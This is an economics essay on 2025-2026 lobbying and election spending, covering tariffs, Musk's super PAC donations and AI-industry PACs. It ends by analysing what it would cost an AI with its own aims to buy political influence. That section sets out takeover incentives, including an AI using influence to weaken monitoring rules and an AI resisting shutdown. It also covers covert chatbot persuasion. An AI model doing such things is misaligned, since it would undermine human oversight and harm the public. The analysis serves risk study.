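In 2025 companies could suddenly gain or lose a great deal from decisions in Washington. The Trump administration raised, lowered and suspended tariffs without asking Congress, and exempted particular products. According to the Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying*, a company could win an exemption by persuading the right person in the White House or the office of the US Trade Representative.

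Organisations spent $3.77 billion on federal lobbying in the first three quarters of the year, 12 percent more than in 2024. Bloomberg Government found that lobbyists' filings on trade rose by 42 percent over the whole year, on taxation by 20 percent, on manufacturing by 18 percent and on defence by 14 percent. Among government offices, the Trade Representative, the vice president's office and the National Economic Council had the largest increases.

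More than 800 companies hired new lobbyists to work on trade or tariffs, about double the previous record, set in 2019, another year of tariff disputes. Some, such as Walmart, were large companies that could easily have afforded them before.

Consumption is unlikely to explain the 42 percent increase from the year before, because companies had no obvious reason to start enjoying customs policy more. The increase was greatest where decisions had become most valuable, as one would expect if companies were investing.

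Clients also seem to have paid for access more than for expertise. Ballard Partners, whose founder was a leading fundraiser for Trump, earned more than $88 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026). That was over 350 percent more than in 2024. Two former Ballard lobbyists had become White House chief of staff and attorney general. At Akin, where a trade specialist helps lead the lobbying practice, revenue rose 15 percent.

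The benefit to clients is harder to establish. The Japanese company Nippon Steel hired Ballard in 2024, after Trump had said he would not let it buy U.S. Steel, and in June 2025 Trump agreed to the purchase. Nippon would have lobbied for the deal with or without Ballard, so the timing does not show that Ballard changed Trump's mind.

The surge was still small compared with the stakes. Spending rose by about $400 million over nine months, which equals the yearly cost of a 10 percent tariff on $4 billion of imports. The United States imports more than $3 trillion of goods a year.

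A modest response may still be rational. In Tullock's lottery with equal rivals, spending rises in proportion to the prize. But when a firm faces mainly inertia, its best spending is √(Vk) − k, where V is the value of the prize and k is the strength of the inertia. If k is small relative to V, this rises roughly with the square root of the prize, so a firm should spend only about twice as much when the prize quadruples.

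The surge fits several explanations equally well, because three things changed together and any one of them would have given companies reason to spend more. Policies became more valuable. Companies began to seek exemptions for their own products, which they did not have to share with competitors. Decisions also moved from Congress, where one member could offer the same favour for less than another, to a single administration, where the official in charge has no such competition.

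### What Elon Musk gained and lost

Musk spent about $288 million on the 2024 elections, helping Trump and other Republicans. Bombardini and Trebbi calculate that this was about 0.25 percent of the revenue of his two main companies, Tesla and SpaceX. That is five times the S&P 500 average on their broader measure. The money was Musk's own, but he owns enough of both companies to receive much of any benefit to them.

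Trump won and put Musk in charge of DOGE, a task force for cutting government spending. Bombardini and Trebbi describe the access Musk gained as unprecedented. His money was only one reason, since he had also campaigned for Trump and owned the social media site X. Nobody can say whether Trump would have lost without Musk.

Musk's access did not give him control of policy. In 2025 he publicly opposed Trump's main tax and spending bill, but Congress passed it, ending a tax credit that had helped Tesla sell cars. That spring he also supported the losing side in an expensive race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Weeks after that race, he said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future (Mesa, 2026, *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*).

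Musk then spent far more. Published totals for 2026 differ because some leave out state filings or gifts made late in the campaign. Federal filings showed $445.6 million up to 14 October, and he added $40.9 million at the end of the campaign, which gives the $486 million reported in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026). The New York Times counted $474 million before the election because it included state filings, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘I’ve done enough’*. Adding the late gifts to that figure gives the $515 million that Porter (2026) reports in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed*. After the election, his super PAC, America PAC, returned $20 million to him.

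By mid-October, America PAC had received $216 million and the Senate Leadership Fund, the main Republican super PAC for Senate races, $168 million, according to *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk's political influence* (Cameron, 2026). More than $200 million went towards races in Texas. Ken Paxton, the Republican Senate candidate there, lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Texas Senate race since 1988. The Republican governor also lost. Democrats won both houses of Congress. Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost.

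Results for the largest outside groups look even worse for Republicans. The table uses figures from PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) for general election races with a declared winner. Money counts as backing the winner if a group spent it for the winner or against the loser.

| Group | Party it supports | Spending | Share that backed the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Leadership Fund | Republican | $345.1 million | 3% |
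| Congressional Leadership Fund | Republican | $221.5 million | 4% |
| America PAC | Republican | $86.7 million | 1% |
| WinSenate | Democratic | $281.5 million | 100% |
| House Majority PAC | Democratic | $275.8 million | 91% |

Such scores mostly reflect which party had a good year. The Democratic groups did not spend several times as much as the Republican ones, and there is no sign that their advertisements were 30 times as effective. Across all races, Semblen found that the winner had more money behind them in 330 of 366. This opposite pattern is just as misleading, since favourites and sitting members attract more money because they are likely to win.

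The effect of Musk's spending depends on how his candidates would have done without him. He said in November that he felt "pretty foolish" about the spending and would probably spend less if he could do it again, but added that "maybe it would have been much worse without that".

Tullock's lottery gives a rough idea of when such a gamble makes sense. Outside groups spent $1.91 billion on the Republican side of House and Senate races and $1.71 billion on the Democratic side. Suppose control of Congress were the only prize and $500 million of the Republican money came from Musk. In the lottery, removing his money would lower the Republicans' chance of winning from 53 to 45 percent. He would break even if a Republican Congress were worth about $6.6 billion to him. If money had much less effect, with β at 0.1, a Republican Congress would have to be worth about $66 billion to him.

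ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) calls Musk a trillionaire. $6.6 billion is less than 1 percent of a $1 trillion fortune, so he could have made a reasonable bet and lost. But $515 million is also a small enough share of his wealth to be consumption, like $52 for someone with $100,000. His spending therefore cannot show whether he wanted profit, a Congress that shared his opinions or the pleasure of taking part.

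Musk's case does show that a donor who needs no partners may spend on a scale that no ordinary company attempts. Free-riding could explain that difference, but so could Musk's freedom to spend his own money without answering to anyone, while a chief executive answers to a board and shareholders. The spending may also have brought him political trouble. Porter reports that Democrats have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump when they take control of Congress in January.

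### The AI industry and its opponents

Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with around $100 million. It wants light regulation of AI and a single set of national rules that would override state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Meta set up its own committees, mainly for state elections, which the federal totals do not cover.

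A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its donors include Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to the related nonprofit, Public First Action, on the condition that the money not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Two networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million of this in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who was seeking the Democratic nomination in a New York City district. As a state legislator, Bores had helped write the RAISE Act, New York's law on the safety of advanced AI. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spending about $15 million for him.

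Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated one of its opponents without getting a representative who clearly shared its aims. Public First lost despite spending nearly twice as much as Leading the Future.

In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. As with Musk's candidates, the Democrats' good year could explain much of the pattern in these losses.

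### Whether unspent money moved legislators

Leading the Future ended the elections with just over $20 million unspent. It had copied the strategy of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, which built up a large fund before the 2024 elections and used it to punish critics and help allies in both parties. The strategy seemed to depend on threatening to spend money without having to spend it, as in Chamon and Kaplan's model.

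Fairshake's best-known target was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost his seat in 2024. The network quickly claimed credit. In July 2025 Congress passed a law on stablecoins, which are digital coins tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. The crypto industry wanted the law, and many Democrats voted for it. Fear of losing their seats as Brown did may have influenced some of them. But the president also supported the law, and some members probably agreed with it, so the vote is weak evidence that the threat of Fairshake's spending changed votes.

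The threat became less believable in 2026. Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, even though the crypto industry spent $64 million trying to stop him, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, and about half of its $154.5 million had backed losers. White argues that much of these groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them.

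Brown lost in a good year for Republicans and won in a good year for Democrats, so we can't tell from either result how much the money mattered. The threat of such spending may work anyway, because a senator who believed in 2025 that Fairshake had ended Brown's career had reason to be careful, even if the belief was wrong.

There is less reason to think that Leading the Future's reserve influenced anyone. There seems to be no documented case of AI super PAC money deciding a bill's fate. The RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, as The Paypers reported in November 2026, even though one of the legislators who wrote it became the network's main target. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

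Leading the Future probably kept the money because spending it had become risky. Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. On election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. An advertisement paid for by an AI company's backers could then lose a candidate votes, making the return on further spending negative.

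The network also made its spending harder to trace by sending more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. If the aim was to avoid attention, the move fits the view that voters' anger holds down open spending.

Trump's own super PAC, MAGA Inc., spent its reserve instead of saving it for threats. It had more than $304 million in cash at the start of 2026, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*. By the end of the elections it had spent $471 million and had almost nothing left, according to Political Wire's *Trump’s Super PAC Spent Nearly All Its Cash* (2026). In Chamon and Kaplan's theory, a group that mainly wants its party to win should spend this way. The reserve may still have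 kept some Republicans loyal before it was spent, but there is no record of that.

### Whether opposition raised the price

In the New York primary, the two networks together spent almost three times as much as Leading the Future spent alone. Bores's case supports the idea that influence is cheap only when no rival is spending. It is less clear that Leading the Future spent more because of Public First, since nobody knows what it would have spent unopposed.

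The two networks were also trying to influence voters, whereas the rivals in Groseclose and Snyder's model pay legislators directly. A close primary can cost $23 million even if a legislator would have changed a vote for far less. Testing the model would require knowing what AI companies offered members of Congress before and after Public First appeared, and no record of that exists.

Opposition can also reduce what a campaign is worth. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and it gave Lasher a reason to take a position on AI safety too. A company that lobbies quietly over one sentence in a long bill is much less likely to draw this kind of attention. OpenAI spent nearly $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Anthropic spent $3.1 million, far less than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on elections. OpenAI had increased its lobbying spending by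 nearly 70 percent and Anthropic by more than 330 percent.

### What the events rule out

The response to *Citizens United* rules out legal limits as the main reason corporations spend little on elections, and the surge of 2025 rules out consumption as a general explanation for lobbying. The 2026 results show that a donor with enough money cannot simply buy an election. They do not show that money buys little, because Musk's gains after 2024 came from access to a winning candidate and would not be counted in a study of win rates.

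Free-riding can still explain why industries neglect shared benefits, but not why lobbying for private tariff exemptions remained so small compared with their likely value. The threat model may still apply to crypto, where legislators had seen a senator defeated, but the evidence for AI points towards a retreat.

Low returns and voter anger are especially hard to tell apart as explanations for low spending, because a super PAC will stay out of a contested race whether its advertisements do nothing or do harm. Spending on lobbying and hidden channels can help distinguish them, since these should attract much more money only if public anger is the main obstacle.

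## What the explanations imply about an AI buying influence

Companies and campaigns already use AI systems to seek political influence, for instance to write comments on a proposed regulation or to talk to voters. An AI could also buy influence to pursue its own aims, using money it controls. There seems to be no documented case of this, so any estimate of what it would cost has to come from economic models and the behaviour of human donors.

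### Why a low price matters

An AI with its own aims might seek political influence lawfully or try to seize power. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) sets out the main argument for fearing a seizure, which is that AI agents much more intelligent than people would plausibly have reason to seek power over humans if they had the wrong objectives, because power would help them achieve those objectives. Carlsmith's later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds that a rational AI would attempt a takeover only if its incentives favoured one. Those incentives depend partly on what the AI could get without a takeover.

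Suppose an AI values complete control at 100, a failed takeover at 0, and whatever it can get lawfully at 60. Attempting a takeover makes sense only if the chance of success is above 60 percent. If political influence is cheap and raises the value of lawful action to 90, the chance has to be above 90 percent. An AI with modest goals, such as a fixed amount of computing power, might get nearly everything it wants lawfully. But if its goals require most of the world's resources, lawful action might be worth only 1, and a 2 percent chance of success would be enough. Cheap influence wouldn't deter an AI that was certain to succeed, unless it could get everything it wanted lawfully.

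In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a related case for peace between people and AIs. Companies own their AI systems and have reason to switch off or reprogram one with the wrong goals, which gives a capable AI reason to resist. In their model, each side does best by disabling the other, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting advanced AIs make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. People could then give an AI computing power in return for, say, a cure for a cancer, and both sides would gain more from years of such trade than from conflict.

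Political favours differ from this kind of trade because people outside the deal often pay for them. The shirt tariff cost buyers more than twice what the factories gained. An AI that bought similar policies would be acting peacefully but at the public's expense, so the argument for trade doesn't automatically extend to political spending.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and co-authors argue that people could lose influence over the economy, the state and other systems without a takeover, through incremental AI development driven by ordinary incentives. Cheap political influence could contribute to this whether companies or AIs bought it, since each favour might look too small to be worth resisting.

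Cheap influence could also make a later takeover easier. Suppose the AI in the example gets 90 from lawful action and has a 20 percent chance of seizing power, so it doesn't try. If it used its influence to weaken the rules on monitoring AI systems, and this raised its chance to 95 percent, a takeover would become worthwhile. Cheap influence therefore makes AI safer only if the AI cannot use it to remove the obstacles to seizing power.

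*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these gradual scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Political opposition could interrupt that progress, and it is also what makes favours expensive.

### Whether an AI can be a donor

Salib and Goldstein note that AI systems today are property and have no legal rights or duties. An AI that can't own money can't donate it, so the legal donor would be the person or company whose money it directs, and any limits on that donor would still apply.

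Letting AIs hold property would not by itself let them donate. American companies can own property and make contracts, but they may not give their own funds to federal candidates. A legislature could similarly let AIs trade while barring them from taking part in elections.

For now, an AI would also need people to sign forms, register as lobbyists and meet officials. Those people can refuse, and they remain responsible for what they do. Cnockaert (2026), in *AI in lobbying*, reports that Canada's lobbying commissioner expects lobbyists who use AI to act in good faith and take reasonable steps not to mislead anyone with the data they share.

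This dependence is a strong safeguard against improper requests. If each recipient had a 5 percent chance of reporting the request, ten requests would carry a 40 percent chance of exposure. The safeguard is weaker against lawful lobbying, because lobbyists routinely work for clients whose aims they don't share.

### The price under each explanation

If the usual figures miscount political spending, the famous examples of cheap influence are misleading. Some groups pay little because they supply votes or jobs, as the defence contractor in Arizona did. An AI with no workforce would have to provide campaign help of the same value to have as much influence.

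Many donors give because they enjoy taking part in politics, not to buy policy, so total election spending is a poor guide to the price of a favour. Perhaps $13 billion of political spending over two years is meant to influence policy, and an AI that spent $1 billion, all of it for that purpose, would add about 8 percent. But many politicians could still easily refuse a modest gift, because millions of small donors also fund campaigns.

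If money buys little influence, even a very large budget might not buy much. For example, by Kang's estimates for unopposed energy lobbying, ten times the effect would take about 2,800 times the money, so raising a policy's chances by half a percentage point would cost more than $8 billion. Spending on that scale is far outside the range of Kang's data.

The models of weak bargaining imply that favours are cheap when nobody opposes them and few voters notice. A narrow technical rule may fit that description, but a national law that threatens an industry does not. *Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) suggests that an AI could become extremely good at finding actions that benefit both itself and the person it wants to persuade. In politics, such an AI could find favours that an official loses almost nothing by granting, although they might still harm other people.

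Free-riding would hold back a single AI much less than it holds back an industry. Many copies of an AI with one common aim would spend as much as a single firm that received the whole benefit. In the earlier example, that was about 14 times what a hundred firms sharing the benefit would spend in total. The copies could also share what they learned about the rules and officials, so they would pay the cost of starting only once. But if the copies worked for a hundred competing firms, they would have the same reasons to free-ride as those firms.

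Legal limits have had little effect on total spending, so they probably wouldn't add much to the price of influence. The risk of broken promises might be a bigger obstacle for an AI than for a company. A politician who expects future payments has to believe that the AI will still exist and control the money, but its owner could switch it off or change its goals. The same doubt would weaken any threat to spend money against a politician later. Politicians might therefore want to be paid first, and the AI would then bear the risk that they break their promises.

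### A technical rule and a national law

Suppose a change to a technical rule would be worth $20 million to a buyer, and a national law would be worth $2 billion. The buyer could be a company using an AI or an AI with its own aims. For an AI with its own aims, these values are the most it would be willing to pay. The chance of winning is again X/(X + k), where X is the buyer's spending and k is the strength of opposition and inertia. An even chance therefore costs k, and a 90 percent chance costs nine times k.

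Nobody has measured k for decisions like these, so the values in the table are assumptions. Bloomberg Government found that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, and the first row for the national law assumes opposition of that size.

| Decision | Opposition and inertia (k) | Best spending | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical rule, very little resistance | $10,000 | $437,000 | 98% |
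| Technical rule, no organised opponent | $100,000 | $1.3 million | 93% |
| Technical rule, after a rival notices | $5 million | $5 million | 50% |
| National law, moderate opposition | $130 million | $380 million | 75% |
| National law, strong opposition | $500 million | $500 million | 50% |
| National law, very strong opposition | $1.5 billion | $232 million | 13% |

With no organised opponent, an even chance of changing the technical rule costs $100,000, or 0.5 percent of what the change is worth. An even chance of passing the national law costs at least $130 million, or 6.5 percent of its value. Even in the easiest case, the law costs 13 times as much relative to its value.

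These prices would favour many small purchases over one large one. For the $380 million in the fourth row, the buyer could try to change about 290 technical rules and expect to win about 270 of them, worth $5.4 billion in total. Spending the same money on the law would bring an expected $1.5 billion. This is the pattern we would fear in the gradual scenarios, but it would be hard to sustain. One buyer is unlikely to find 290 rules worth $20 million each, and so many changes in its favour would attract attention. If opponents then raised k to $5 million for every rule, the buyer's most profitable total spending would rise to about $1.4 billion, and it would expect to win only half of the rules.

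Even a k of $100,000 may be much too low for an unopposed rule. Kang estimates that spending $3 million adds 0.05 percentage points to a proposal's chance of passing. To match that estimate, k would have to be about $6 billion, and the buyer should then spend nothing on either decision. But Kang studied proposals in Congress, most of which fail regardless of spending, and a small change to an agency's rule may be easier to get.

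A case from Southern California shows how an AI tool might affect a regulator, although the rule was not obscure and had opponents. In June 2025, the region's air quality agency voted on a rule setting fees for new gas furnaces and water heaters. According to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a consultant used CiviClick, an advocacy platform that advertises its AI, to generate more than 20,000 comments against the rule. Items on the agency's agenda usually attract a handful of comments at most. The agency's board rejected the rule 7 to 5.

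Agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board. But about 40 local governments also opposed the plan, a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge it in court, and about 250 people attended the meeting. It is unclear what the AI did, and nobody has disclosed the cost. CiviClick's chief executive said the campaign had contacted over half a million people, which suggests that much of the work was ordinary outreach.

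The agency asked a small sample of the supposed senders whether they had written. Only five replied, and three of them knew nothing about the messages. CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports that legislators then asked for an investigation. The comments mattered to officials because they seemed to show what thousands of residents wanted. If such campaigns become common, officials will probably give comments less weight, and each campaign will have less effect.

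### What it costs to persuade a voter

An AI could also influence politicians by changing what voters think. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates the cost of doing this with a chatbot. In its first experiment, a conversation raised support for letting unauthorised immigrants pay lower in-state college fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher had about the same effect.

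They then advertised on Meta's platforms to find people outside the experiment who would talk to the chatbot. The campaign cost $199.74 and led to 55 conversations. Including about 5 cents of computing, each conversation cost $3.68. If one conversation in twenty changes someone's mind, each persuaded voter costs $3.68/0.05, or about $74. The table compares this with other methods.

| Method | Estimated cost per persuaded voter |
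|---|---|
| Chatbot, people recruited through a paid survey site | $48 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by advertisements offering $1 | $53 |
| Chatbot, people recruited by advertisements without payment | $74 |
| Video advertisement | $100 |

The chatbot's advantage depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that a chatbot would be as effective in real life as in the experiment, while a video would keep only 1 percent of its effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked about video. The median estimate was 14 percent, which would reduce the cost of persuading a voter by video to about $7. If chatbots also kept only 14 percent of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. And a person who changes their mind about college fees may still vote for the same candidate as before.

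Cheaper computing would hardly change these estimates, because nearly all the money is spent on getting people to talk. Without the 5 cents for computing, the $74 would fall only to $73. Finding enough people is also difficult. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the paid advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 57,000 persuaded voters.

More persuasive AI could reduce the cost further. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems changed opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional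 canvassers did.

Speed seems to explain most of the AI's advantage over human debaters. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Persuasion rose with the number of factual claims, whether or not they were true. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that in another experiment, the most persuasive AI arguments tended to be the least accurate.

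In another test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £23 in wages. AI therefore makes persuasion much cheaper once someone has agreed to talk.

Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. At $2.39 per conversation, the lowest price Chen and colleagues found, a 1.9-point effect implies a cost of about $126 per person still persuaded.

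The company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't have to pay for conversations, because its users start them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested how much such a company could change its users' views. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 people to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

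The hidden arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. They shifted support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, too small to distinguish from zero, while the open conversation shifted it by 21 points. The effect was small partly because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the group never encountered it. But people who did receive the arguments also changed their views much less than people in the open conversation.

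Users also rated the chatbot as more biased than the control group did and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues point out that outsiders could detect hidden persuasion by checking a chatbot's answers. They add that small effects could still matter in a close election, and that further training might make a chatbot more persuasive than their instructions did.

AI's success at persuading people in experiments has probably not carried over to the wider world, according to Tadepalli's *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) and Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). The experiments suggest that, for anyone buying influence, access to people's attention is now scarcer than good arguments.

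### AI in lobbying work

There is much less evidence on lobbying, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI reduces the cost of changing a law. Lobbyists who spoke to Cnockaert said AI saves time but can't replace strategy or relationships. If access depends mainly on relationships, cheaper research and drafting will reduce only a small part of the cost.

Some of the time that AI saves may also become work for someone else. Congressional staff now use chatbots to draft legislation, and *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan 2026) reports that the lawyers who prepare House bills spend longer correcting these drafts than they would have spent writing them. More proposals also compete for the same officials' time, so an additional proposal may be less likely to succeed than before.

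### Rivals with the same tools

AI will do little to reduce the price of influence if everyone uses it. Nearly six in ten of the 213 American political consultants surveyed by their trade association in March 2026 said they used AI every day (AAPC, 2026). Use was growing in both parties, although Democratic consultants were somewhat behind. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns were testing AI text messages to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them.

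The lottery model shows which favours would become cheaper. Let R be what rivals spend and I the inertia that remains without them, so that k = R + I. If AI makes everyone's dollar a times as effective, the buyer's chance of winning becomes

aX/(aX + aR + I) = X/(X + R + I/a).

Suppose AI makes each side's dollars ten times as effective. Overcoming inertia then takes a tenth of the money, but matching rivals' spending takes as much as before. For the technical rule with no organised opponent, the cost of an even chance falls from $100,000 to $10,000. For the national law, if $120 million of the $130 million is needed to match rivals, the cost falls only to $121 million. AI would therefore widen the relative difference in price between obscure and contested decisions.

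Cheap persuasion could also create new opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that it might help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. If AI helped consumers notice a narrow rule and organise against it, the rule would no longer be cheap to change.

However, rivals may not have equal access to AI systems. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the best systems may go to those who already have the most money, and that developers could decide which positions their models will argue for. In the second case, developers would gain influence even if all their customers had equal access, and an AI company that wanted a favour would have an advantage its rivals could not buy.

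### What public distrust adds

Distrust of AI doesn't seem to make its arguments less persuasive. Chen and colleagues had their chatbot identify itself as a human to some people and as an AI to others, and found no difference in its effect. Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that labelling a message as AI-generated doesn't reduce its influence.

Distrust is more likely to raise the price that politicians ask. In 2026 the AI industry's super PACs largely avoided contested general elections, where their support could become an issue. If taking AI-linked money lost a candidate 2,000 votes, and winning a vote costs $100 to $400, the candidate would need $200,000 to $800,000 to make up the loss. An AI known to be acting for itself would probably alarm voters more than a company does, so its support might lose a candidate more votes than any lawful gift could win back.
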